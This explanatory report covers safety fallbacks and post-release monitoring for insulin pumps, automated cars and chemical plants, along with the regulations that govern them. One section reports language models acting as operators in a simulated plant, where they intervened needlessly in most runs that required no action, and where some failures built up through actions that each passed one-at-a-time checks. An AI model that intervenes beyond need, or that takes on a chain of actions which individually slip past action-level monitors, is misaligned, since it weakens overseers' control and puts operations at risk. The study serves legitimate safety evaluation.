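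The obvious remedy is to record every intervention, including when the warning came, what the person did and when. The program can then treat a normal outcome after glucose tablets differently from one after no action. But someone with low glucose may not stop to enter the sugar they are eating. Amazu and colleagues point out that process plants often log manual interventions already but rarely analyse them, and that one gas company recorded them in a way that made it hard to extract useful measures of behaviour.

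People don't ignore warnings at random, so retraining only on ignored warnings can bias the model, even though nobody changed those outcomes. If people mainly ignore warnings they correctly judge to be false, the ignored cases will make the risk look too low. If they mainly sleep through warnings, the data will include many cases from the night and few from the hours after lunch.

A *silent trial* avoids this selection. The monitor runs and records its predictions, but nobody hears an alarm, so the trial shows what happens without one. For a fault that happens to each person once in 100 days, 40 people would have to take part for 50 days to produce about 20 examples. The trial is easiest to justify before release, when nobody knows whether the monitor works and participants still have their usual alarms. After release, a silent trial would withhold a useful warning. The results also become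 outdated once people start to rely on the alarm and check their glucose less often.

In simulation, a developer can run the same fault with and without a response, and the difference in outcome is the effect of the response. Nobody gets hurt, and the developer can repeat rare faults as often as necessary. The resulting labels are only as accurate as the simulated body, so the developer needs to check the simulator against the few real cases in which nobody intervened.

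### When stopping is dangerous

Some warnings will get no response because the person is asleep, distracted or too ill to act, so the system needs a fallback. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, explains that driving automation counts as high if the car can reach a *minimal-risk condition* by itself. Trains without staff fall back to a safe halt, which is one reason driverless metro lines are possible.

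The minimum risk manoeuvre in the lane-keeping regulation takes the same approach. It is much safer than driving on without a competent driver, but a stopped car can become a hazard to others, as the San Francisco power cut showed.

A chemical plant is harder to stop, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. Stopping a plant means lost production, and Alhazmi notes that accidents are concentrated during startup and shutdown. Safety systems can still trip the plant, but only as a last resort.

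For an insulin pump, the right fallback depends on the user's glucose and on how much insulin is still active. Suspending delivery is sensible when glucose is heading too low, even though it cannot undo earlier doses. But *GlucOS* warns that stopping can be dangerous if glucose is high and there is too little active insulin. A pump that suspended delivery whenever its data looked strange could therefore leave the user short of insulin because of a harmless sensor error. If the pump suspects a blockage, changing the dose cannot fix it, and somebody has to replace the tubing.

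The system responds in stages. It compares the actual change in glucose with the change predicted from the insulin given. If glucose is falling slightly faster than predicted, the system raises the glucose target by up to 10 mg/dL. If the difference reaches 30 mg/dL per hour, it stops insulin delivery until glucose matches the prediction again. It alerts the user and switches to manual dosing only if the problem lasts more than two hours.

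Over 90 days with one user, this check was violated 9% of the time, or about two hours a day, which would have been too often for an alarm. But the first responses are automatic and easy to reverse, so the user never had to switch to manual mode. The longest violation lasted 65 minutes. The developers reviewed one week with him and found five violations of half an hour or more, all caused by exercise. As fault warnings, these were false alarms, but giving less insulin was still a reasonable response to exercise.

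The same check would not solve the delayed-dose problem. It detects glucose that is falling too fast, so it would trigger only after the delayed dose had begun to act. By then, stopping the pump would not help much.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Another fallback is to switch to a simpler controller that engineers can check thoroughly. In *GlucOS*, a neural network proposes insulin doses in advance, for instance before a predicted meal. A simple PID controller calculates a second dose from current glucose and the insulin already given. The system normally follows the neural network but tracks how much more or less insulin it has given than the PID controller would have. Once the difference reaches a limit, the system keeps the dose within bounds set by the PID controller.

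This assumes that all correct dosing methods should give about the same total insulin over a long enough time, since they have to cover the same food. They differ mainly in timing, so the neural network may give up to three hours' worth of background insulin early. Background insulin is the steady supply a person needs even without eating. If the expected meal never comes, the body's own glucose production should gradually use up the extra insulin.

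Gradual delivery is important. Suppose the user needs 1 unit an hour, each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, and insulin peaks after an hour. If the network gives 3 units at once and the pump then stops for three hours, the total is correct, but after a little over two hours glucose would be about 64 mg/dL lower than with steady delivery, enough to take someone from 120 to 56. The limit makes the worst case much smaller, but the developers acknowledge that a wrong prediction can still cause hypoglycaemia.

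They tested the limit on 21 simulated patients by making the neural network give ten times the correct dose. The patients spent all their time below 70 mg/dL without the limit, but were in range 78% of the time with it, compared with 88% with correct dosing. When the neural network worked properly, the limit barely reduced time in range, which still averaged 87%, compared with 82% for the simple controller alone.

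The dosing function has 25 lines of code, while the equivalent in one open-source system has 1,192. Its small size made it practical to prove mathematically that the critical code does what it should. The proofs led the developers to nine bugs, all outside the core algorithms, in places such as user settings, which affected the dosing in subtle ways. This matters for other systems too, since people change settings often. The proofs assume that the sensor and pump hardware work, so they would not cover a broken cartridge ring like the one in the MiniMed pumps.

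Evidence from real use is limited. Seven people used the system, but six were the students who had only the predictive alerts. The seventh has used it to deliver insulin since November 2023. In his first full week with the neural network, his glucose was in range 97.2% of the time, up from 96.3%, and never below 70 mg/dL. The pump followed the simple controller's command 27% of the time, and the simple controller and the neural network agreed another 33% of the time. These are excellent results, but they come from one person whose control was already exceptionally good, and one week is too short for many rare faults to occur.

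### Recovery instead of abstention

Some systems, such as a network that steers from camera images, may have no simpler controller that can take over using the same data. For these cases, Lin and Lee propose "monitor and recover" instead of abstaining when the data look unfamiliar. The system should watch for actual safety violations, as the forecasting monitors described earlier do, and try to repair unfamiliar data so that the network can continue.

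Their example of recovery comes from earlier work on images affected by bad weather or other corruption. A program learns by trial and error which series of adjustments, such as removing noise or changing the contrast, brings the images closer to the training data. The method restored part of the lost accuracy without retraining the original network. The tests involved image classifiers rather than vehicles or other controlled systems, so they do not show that a car could keep driving safely this way.

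The approach also depends on the type of shift. Brightening a dark image helps because the road and the right response to it have not changed. In the delayed-dose example, the glucose readings are accurate, but the relation between dose and effect has changed. Adjusting the readings until they looked normal would hide the only sign of the fault.

### Reasoning models in a simulated chemical plant

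Alhazmi tested a more ambitious fallback, in which a language model does the operator's job. The plant is the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation based on a real chemical process. Ordinary controllers keep the plant near its normal operating point. The language model runs when a new alarm goes off and at least every two hours, up to 12 times per simulation. The model receives a summary of the measurements, their trends and the estimated time until the plant reaches each safety limit.

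The model can change nine controller targets within set ranges, switch on protective control loops that engineers have already designed, or start one of four prepared procedures, such as cutting production by 25%. It can also do nothing or order a shutdown, but it cannot move a valve directly. A separate program checks each proposal and, for changes to targets or control loops, simulates the next six hours with and without the action. If the action would make a trip more likely or cut too far into a safety margin, the program rejects it, and the model can revise it once.

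There were 13 scenarios, each run three times for up to 48 hours. In five, ordinary control always ended in an automatic shutdown. Five others needed no intervention, and three required a change in product quality that ordinary control could not achieve.

| Control | Runs kept within safety limits (of 39) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary control | 24 |
| With expert-designed protection | 39 |
| With Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 39 |
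| With Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 |
| With DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 |
| With GLM-5.2 | 37 |

The models clearly did better than ordinary control, but reasoning may not have been necessary, because a fixed table of rules with the same information and permitted actions also kept the plant within its limits. The protective loops that solved the dangerous scenarios already existed and only had to be switched on. The advantage of Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort over the rules was in diagnosis. It named the correct cause at some point in all 15 dangerous runs, against 2 of 15 for the rules. A run counted as correct if any of the model's successive diagnoses was right, and its final diagnoses were less accurate.

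The safety checks made no difference to the main result either. Alhazmi removed them in stages, and Claude Sonnet 5 still kept all 39 runs within limits. But the restricted list of actions stayed in place throughout, so the test does not show what would happen if the model could control the valves.

Three of the 156 runs with a language model ended in a shutdown. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort misdiagnosed a problem with the mix of raw materials as a sticking valve. In another, GLM-5.2 started with the right diagnosis but later abandoned it. In the third, GLM-5.2 intervened in a disturbance that would have settled by itself. Both GLM-5.2 failures developed over a series of actions, each of which passed checks that examined one action at a time.

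In the scenarios that needed no intervention, the models still intervened in 42 of 60 runs, and one of those interventions led to a shutdown. The 60 runs represent about 120 days of operation, so at that rate a plant would have roughly three needless shutdowns a year. One event is too few for a reliable estimate, and the rate would differ between models. But real plants spend most of their time in conditions that need no intervention, so the rate of needless shutdowns matters at least as much as the success rate in emergencies.

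The method suits slow processes. In the test, each decision could take up to three minutes and calls to the model were at least 15 minutes apart. In one dangerous scenario, the plant took about six hours to shut down without help. The method would be far too slow for a driver who has a few seconds to react, but it might be fast enough for an insulin user who has an hour or two.

Hidden faults would be a harder test. Alhazmi added no faulty sensors or actuators, and every dangerous scenario had a known remedy. The model depended heavily on its summary. When the summary did not state how far the product was from its target, the model left one quality problem uncorrected in all three runs. After Alhazmi added that figure, the model corrected the problem every time. A pump log that lists a blocked dose as delivered would mislead such a model similarly. The study did not compare the model with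 human operators, but Alhazmi expects their knowledge of a particular plant to be most valuable when the plant stops behaving like its simulation.

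## What must makers and regulators watch once a system is in use?

A single pump's log may not show that a dose was late, and a user who skips several boluses may just have had a busy week. But the pump's maker can compare thousands of logs, and a change too small or too rare to notice in one can be obvious across all of them.

### Why some changes show only across many users

Suppose a software update leads users to forget meal boluses 20% more often. If they forget independently of each other, a count that averages N has a standard deviation of about √N. The difference between N missed boluses before the update and 1.2N after it then has a standard deviation of √(2.2N). For the change to stand out by three standard deviations,

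0.2N = 3 × √(2.2N), which gives N ≈ 495

A single user who misses one bolus a week would need to provide more than nine years of data before the update and as many after it. Ten thousand such users together miss 10,000 boluses in a week, so one week of their data before the update and one week after it is more than enough.

Averaging over many users only cancels out differences that are independent between users. Almost everyone eats differently over Christmas, so a maker that released an update in mid-December could mistake the effect of the holiday for an effect of the software. Releasing the update to half the users first would solve this, because the other half would go through the same holiday without the update.

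An average can also hide who has changed. If 200 of the 10,000 users begin to miss five more boluses a week, the average rises by 0.1, just as it would if everyone had become slightly more forgetful. The average can even rise when nobody changes, because new customers miss more boluses than the early enthusiasts did. To tell these cases apart, the maker has to follow the same people over time and look at the spread as well as the average.

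### What a fleet-level monitor has to record

The monitor needs each device's software version and the date of each update, or nobody can connect a change in behaviour to a release. It also needs settings, overrides and responses to warnings, for the reasons given in earlier sections.

Counts of harm mean little without *exposure*, the amount of use behind them. If one driving system has 100 crashes in 100 million miles and another has 50 in 10 million, the second has half the crashes but five times the crash rate. Total mileage is not enough if drivers switch the system off in rain, so the monitor should record exposure separately for different conditions.

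Near misses provide evidence sooner than crashes because they are more common. By the calculation above, a fleet with 10 serious crashes a month would need about four years of data both before and after an update to reveal a 20% increase. With 1,000 near misses a month, two weeks on each side would be enough. But near misses are useful only while they still predict crashes. People can change that relation too, as the drivers did when they answered attention reminders faster while looking away more.

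Other road users may also adapt. NHTSA has proposed standards for optional cyan lamps that show when a car is driving itself. In a public comment reported in Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*, Maxim Vovenko warns that drivers who expect such a car to be cautious may cut in front of it or brake-check it. If the car always brakes in time, crash statistics won't reveal this behaviour. A log of hard braking could show whether cars with the lamps get cut off more often per mile than cars without them.

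This monitoring intrudes on people's privacy. Glucose readings taken every five minutes can show when someone eats and sleeps, and may suggest pregnancy. A car's log shows where its owner goes. Makers could limit the intrusion by having each device send weekly counts instead of full traces, but following people over time still requires a lasting identifier. As a compromise, NHTSA's public crash data omit the last six digits of the vehicle identification number and the day of the crash, but include a substitute code that shows when two incidents involved the same vehicle.

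### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's main safety duties apply to systems it classes as *high-risk*. In July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety legislation. An insulin pump would probably fall under the later date, if its algorithm counts as AI. Cars are largely exempt from these duties because the Act leaves them to EU vehicle-approval law.

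Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, and override or stop it. It also mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. It does not specify how much time the overseer must have, and a stop button is of limited use once a dose of insulin has been delivered.

Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The insulin program that learned a wrong carb ratio from false meal entries would be a good example. The provision does not apply to a fixed algorithm whose users slowly stop announcing snacks, because the algorithm itself does not learn after release.

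Article 72 comes closest to requiring fleet-level monitoring. Providers must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use them to check that it still meets the Act's requirements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*). Some of the data may come from *deployers*, the organisations that use the system. Someone who wears a pump at home is not a deployer under the Act, so a pump maker would need another source, such as the device itself.

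Monitoring must be proportionate to the risk, and the provider sets it out in a plan. A provider that already has such a plan under other EU product law can add the missing elements to it. The article does not mention changes in users' behaviour, though a provider could hardly explain a fall in performance without looking at them. The plans' level of detail may depend on a template that the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027. Under the original Act, the template would have been part of a binding implementing act, but under the amended text it will be guidance.

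### What the FDA requires of insulin systems

The FDA regulates dosing algorithms like Control-IQ's through *special controls*, conditions written for one type of device. Makers need clinical data that represent the intended users, and a study showing that those users can operate the device safely. The controller must log its commands, malfunctions, alarms (including whether the user acknowledged them) and lost connections. A fleet monitor could use much of this, but the controls do not require makers to search the logs for trends. The FDA can require makers to collect data after release if it considers this necessary to confirm safe use or find rare harms.

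The controls set no minimum warning time and no limit on false alarms. For the glucose sensors these systems use, however, the FDA requires makers to show with 95% confidence that more than 85% of readings below 70 mg/dL are within 15 mg/dL of blood glucose. A similar numerical limit on false low-glucose alarms per week seems feasible, though makers would have to agree on how to count an alarm that the user acted on.

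Makers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days of learning of them. A gradual fall in meal announcements, like the one Royston and colleagues found over four years, is none of these.

The FDA's guidance on planned algorithm changes lets a maker get approval for future updates in advance. The maker describes the changes, how it will test them and what risks they carry. This makes it easier to update an algorithm when users' habits have changed, but the approval covers changes to the device rather than changes in how people use it. In 2025, the FDA also asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. The request, which creates no duties, named user behaviour among the things that can make performance drift.

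### The US crash-reporting order

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, took effect in June 2025. It distinguishes *Level 2* systems (partial automation such as Autopilot) from *automated driving systems*, which are meant to do all the driving under defined conditions.

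A company must report a crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash was serious enough. For Level 2 systems, a crash is serious enough if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, a crash also counts if a vehicle needs towing. The company must file these reports within five days of learning of the crash. For automated driving systems, companies must also file monthly reports of some crashes that only damage property.

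NHTSA's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026) describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects. The order can alert the regulator early, but only after a crash has happened. Commenters had asked NHTSA to collect near misses and mileage as well. It declined both, saying that near misses would add to the reporting burden and that the order is not meant for comparing technologies. It can request mileage later if it opens an investigation.

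The order also covers only physical impacts, so a robotaxi that repeatedly blocked ambulances without touching anything would not appear in the crash reports. In July 2026, NHTSA told developers of driverless cars that it had found a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency services, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

Even serious crashes can go unreported, because a company must report a crash only once it hears of it. *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers two fatal crashes in which Fords using the hands-free BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles. The NTSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot impose rules. Ford collected data on how its system performed, but the cars did not send the company crash data. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation,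 told NHTSA that Ford learned of one crash two weeks later from a social media post and of the other after a month, when investigators called.

Comparisons between makers are unreliable because makers learn of different shares of their crashes. If two makers' cars each have 100 serious crashes, and one maker learns of 90 and the other of 30, the second looks three times as safe. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that publishes the data, warns about this effect and about the missing mileage. Because detecting more crashes makes a maker look less safe, the order gives makers of Level 2 cars little reason to improve their detection.

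NTSB (2026) recommends that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify the maker of reportable crashes automatically. It also wants the cars' crash recorders to store whether the automation was available and engaged, which alerts the driver received, and any system faults. Those records would help investigators reconstruct how a driver responded to a warning, but would not show how that driver's habits had changed over the previous year or how often the same alert had gone off without a crash. The NTSB had earlier asked for reports of miles driven with automation on, but it closed that recommendation in 2026 as "unacceptable action/superseded", and its new recommendations to NHTSA do not include mileage.

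### The United Nations rules

Many countries outside the United States approve vehicles under shared UN regulations. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers driver assistance that the driver must supervise. Its section on monitoring systems in use requires the maker to tell the approval authority "as soon as practical" about any safety-critical event it becomes aware of, if the system was on during the event or in the five seconds before it. As with the American order, this duty depends on what the maker learns.

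The UN's vehicle forum adopted UN Regulation 185, which will cover automated driving systems, on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The UN notified member countries on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The forum also approved a parallel technical regulation for countries with a different legal system for vehicle safety, such as the United States.

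Both texts rely on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes the draft, explains that makers also need a process for monitoring vehicles in use, investigating and reporting safety-relevant events, and learning from them. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules depend more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*.

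This flexibility could help with behavioural drift. Hodge and colleagues argue that a safety case must include evidence that the system will operate safely throughout its life, and that the system should log any violation that would invalidate the case. If the safety case assumes that passengers or remote staff respond in a certain way, the maker would have to check that they still do. But a maker could also write a safety case that barely mentions people, and the reviewing authority would decide whether to accept it.

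On 2 October 2026, the European Commission proposed amendments to the rules that include an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures, according to a document list on GlobalAutoRegs. The San Francisco power cut shows why such a plan could be useful.

| Rule | Evidence on changing user behaviour | Minimum lead time | False-alarm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14, 15 and 72 | Not named; lifetime performance data could include it | None stated | None stated |
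| FDA special controls for insulin dosing | Only if the FDA asks for data after release | None stated | None stated |
| NHTSA crash-reporting order | No; individual crashes only | No | No |
| UN Regulation 171 | Monitoring centres on safety-critical events | No general minimum before harm | No general numerical limit |
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Depends on the safety case and monitoring | Mainly a matter for the safety case | Mainly a matter for the safety case |

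Regulations can set a numerical lead time, as UN Regulation 157 does with its ten-second transition demand. A single number for insulin would be harder to justify, because the time a user needs varies so much.

### Burden and confidentiality

NHTSA estimates that 110 companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on the crash reports it requires, down from 31,319 under the previous version of the requirement. That is about 175 hours per company, or roughly a month of one person's work. The estimate assumes each report takes two hours.

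The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, objects that most of the work comes before a report, because a company has to review every crash it hears about to find out whether it is reportable. Between 2018 and 2022, makers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims a year under a separate rule. Not all involved automated cars, but if each took half an hour to check, these claims alone would add 9,000 hours of work a year. The objection is reasonable, and the work will grow, since about half of new cars in the 2025 model year were available with a form of Level 2 automation.

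The Alliance wants to drop Level 2 reports altogether, arguing that NHTSA has other sources, such as consumer complaints. NHTSA replies that the Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations. They also cover the systems in which a driver's attention matters most, so without them much of the evidence on how people respond to automation would be lost.

If reporting continues, the Alliance wants the window before a crash shortened from 30 seconds to five seconds, as in UN Regulation 171. NHTSA defends the longer window because drivers need time to take over and may be confused about who is driving. Its own Autopilot analysis supports the longer window, since a five-second rule could have excluded 12 of the 55 crashes that followed an accidental switch-off.

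Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three items from the public: the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details are trade secrets but argues that accounts of crashes on public roads should rarely be confidential. NHTSA still sees the withheld information, but without the version and the account, outside researchers cannot easily tell whether an update changed how drivers behave.

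The Alliance also complains, correctly, that crash counts without mileage are of little use for analysis, but that is a reason to collect mileage. NHTSA expects 43 makers to report Level 2 crashes. If each also sent a monthly total of miles driven with automation on, broken down by software version, they would file 516 short reports a year. At two hours each, these reports would add about 5% to NHTSA's estimate of the reporting burden, and they would contain no data about individual drivers. Makers whose cars do not transmit mileage would first need equipment to do so, which would cost far more than the paperwork. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, and it could reconsider the reporting of mileage and near misses during the public consultation on that rule.
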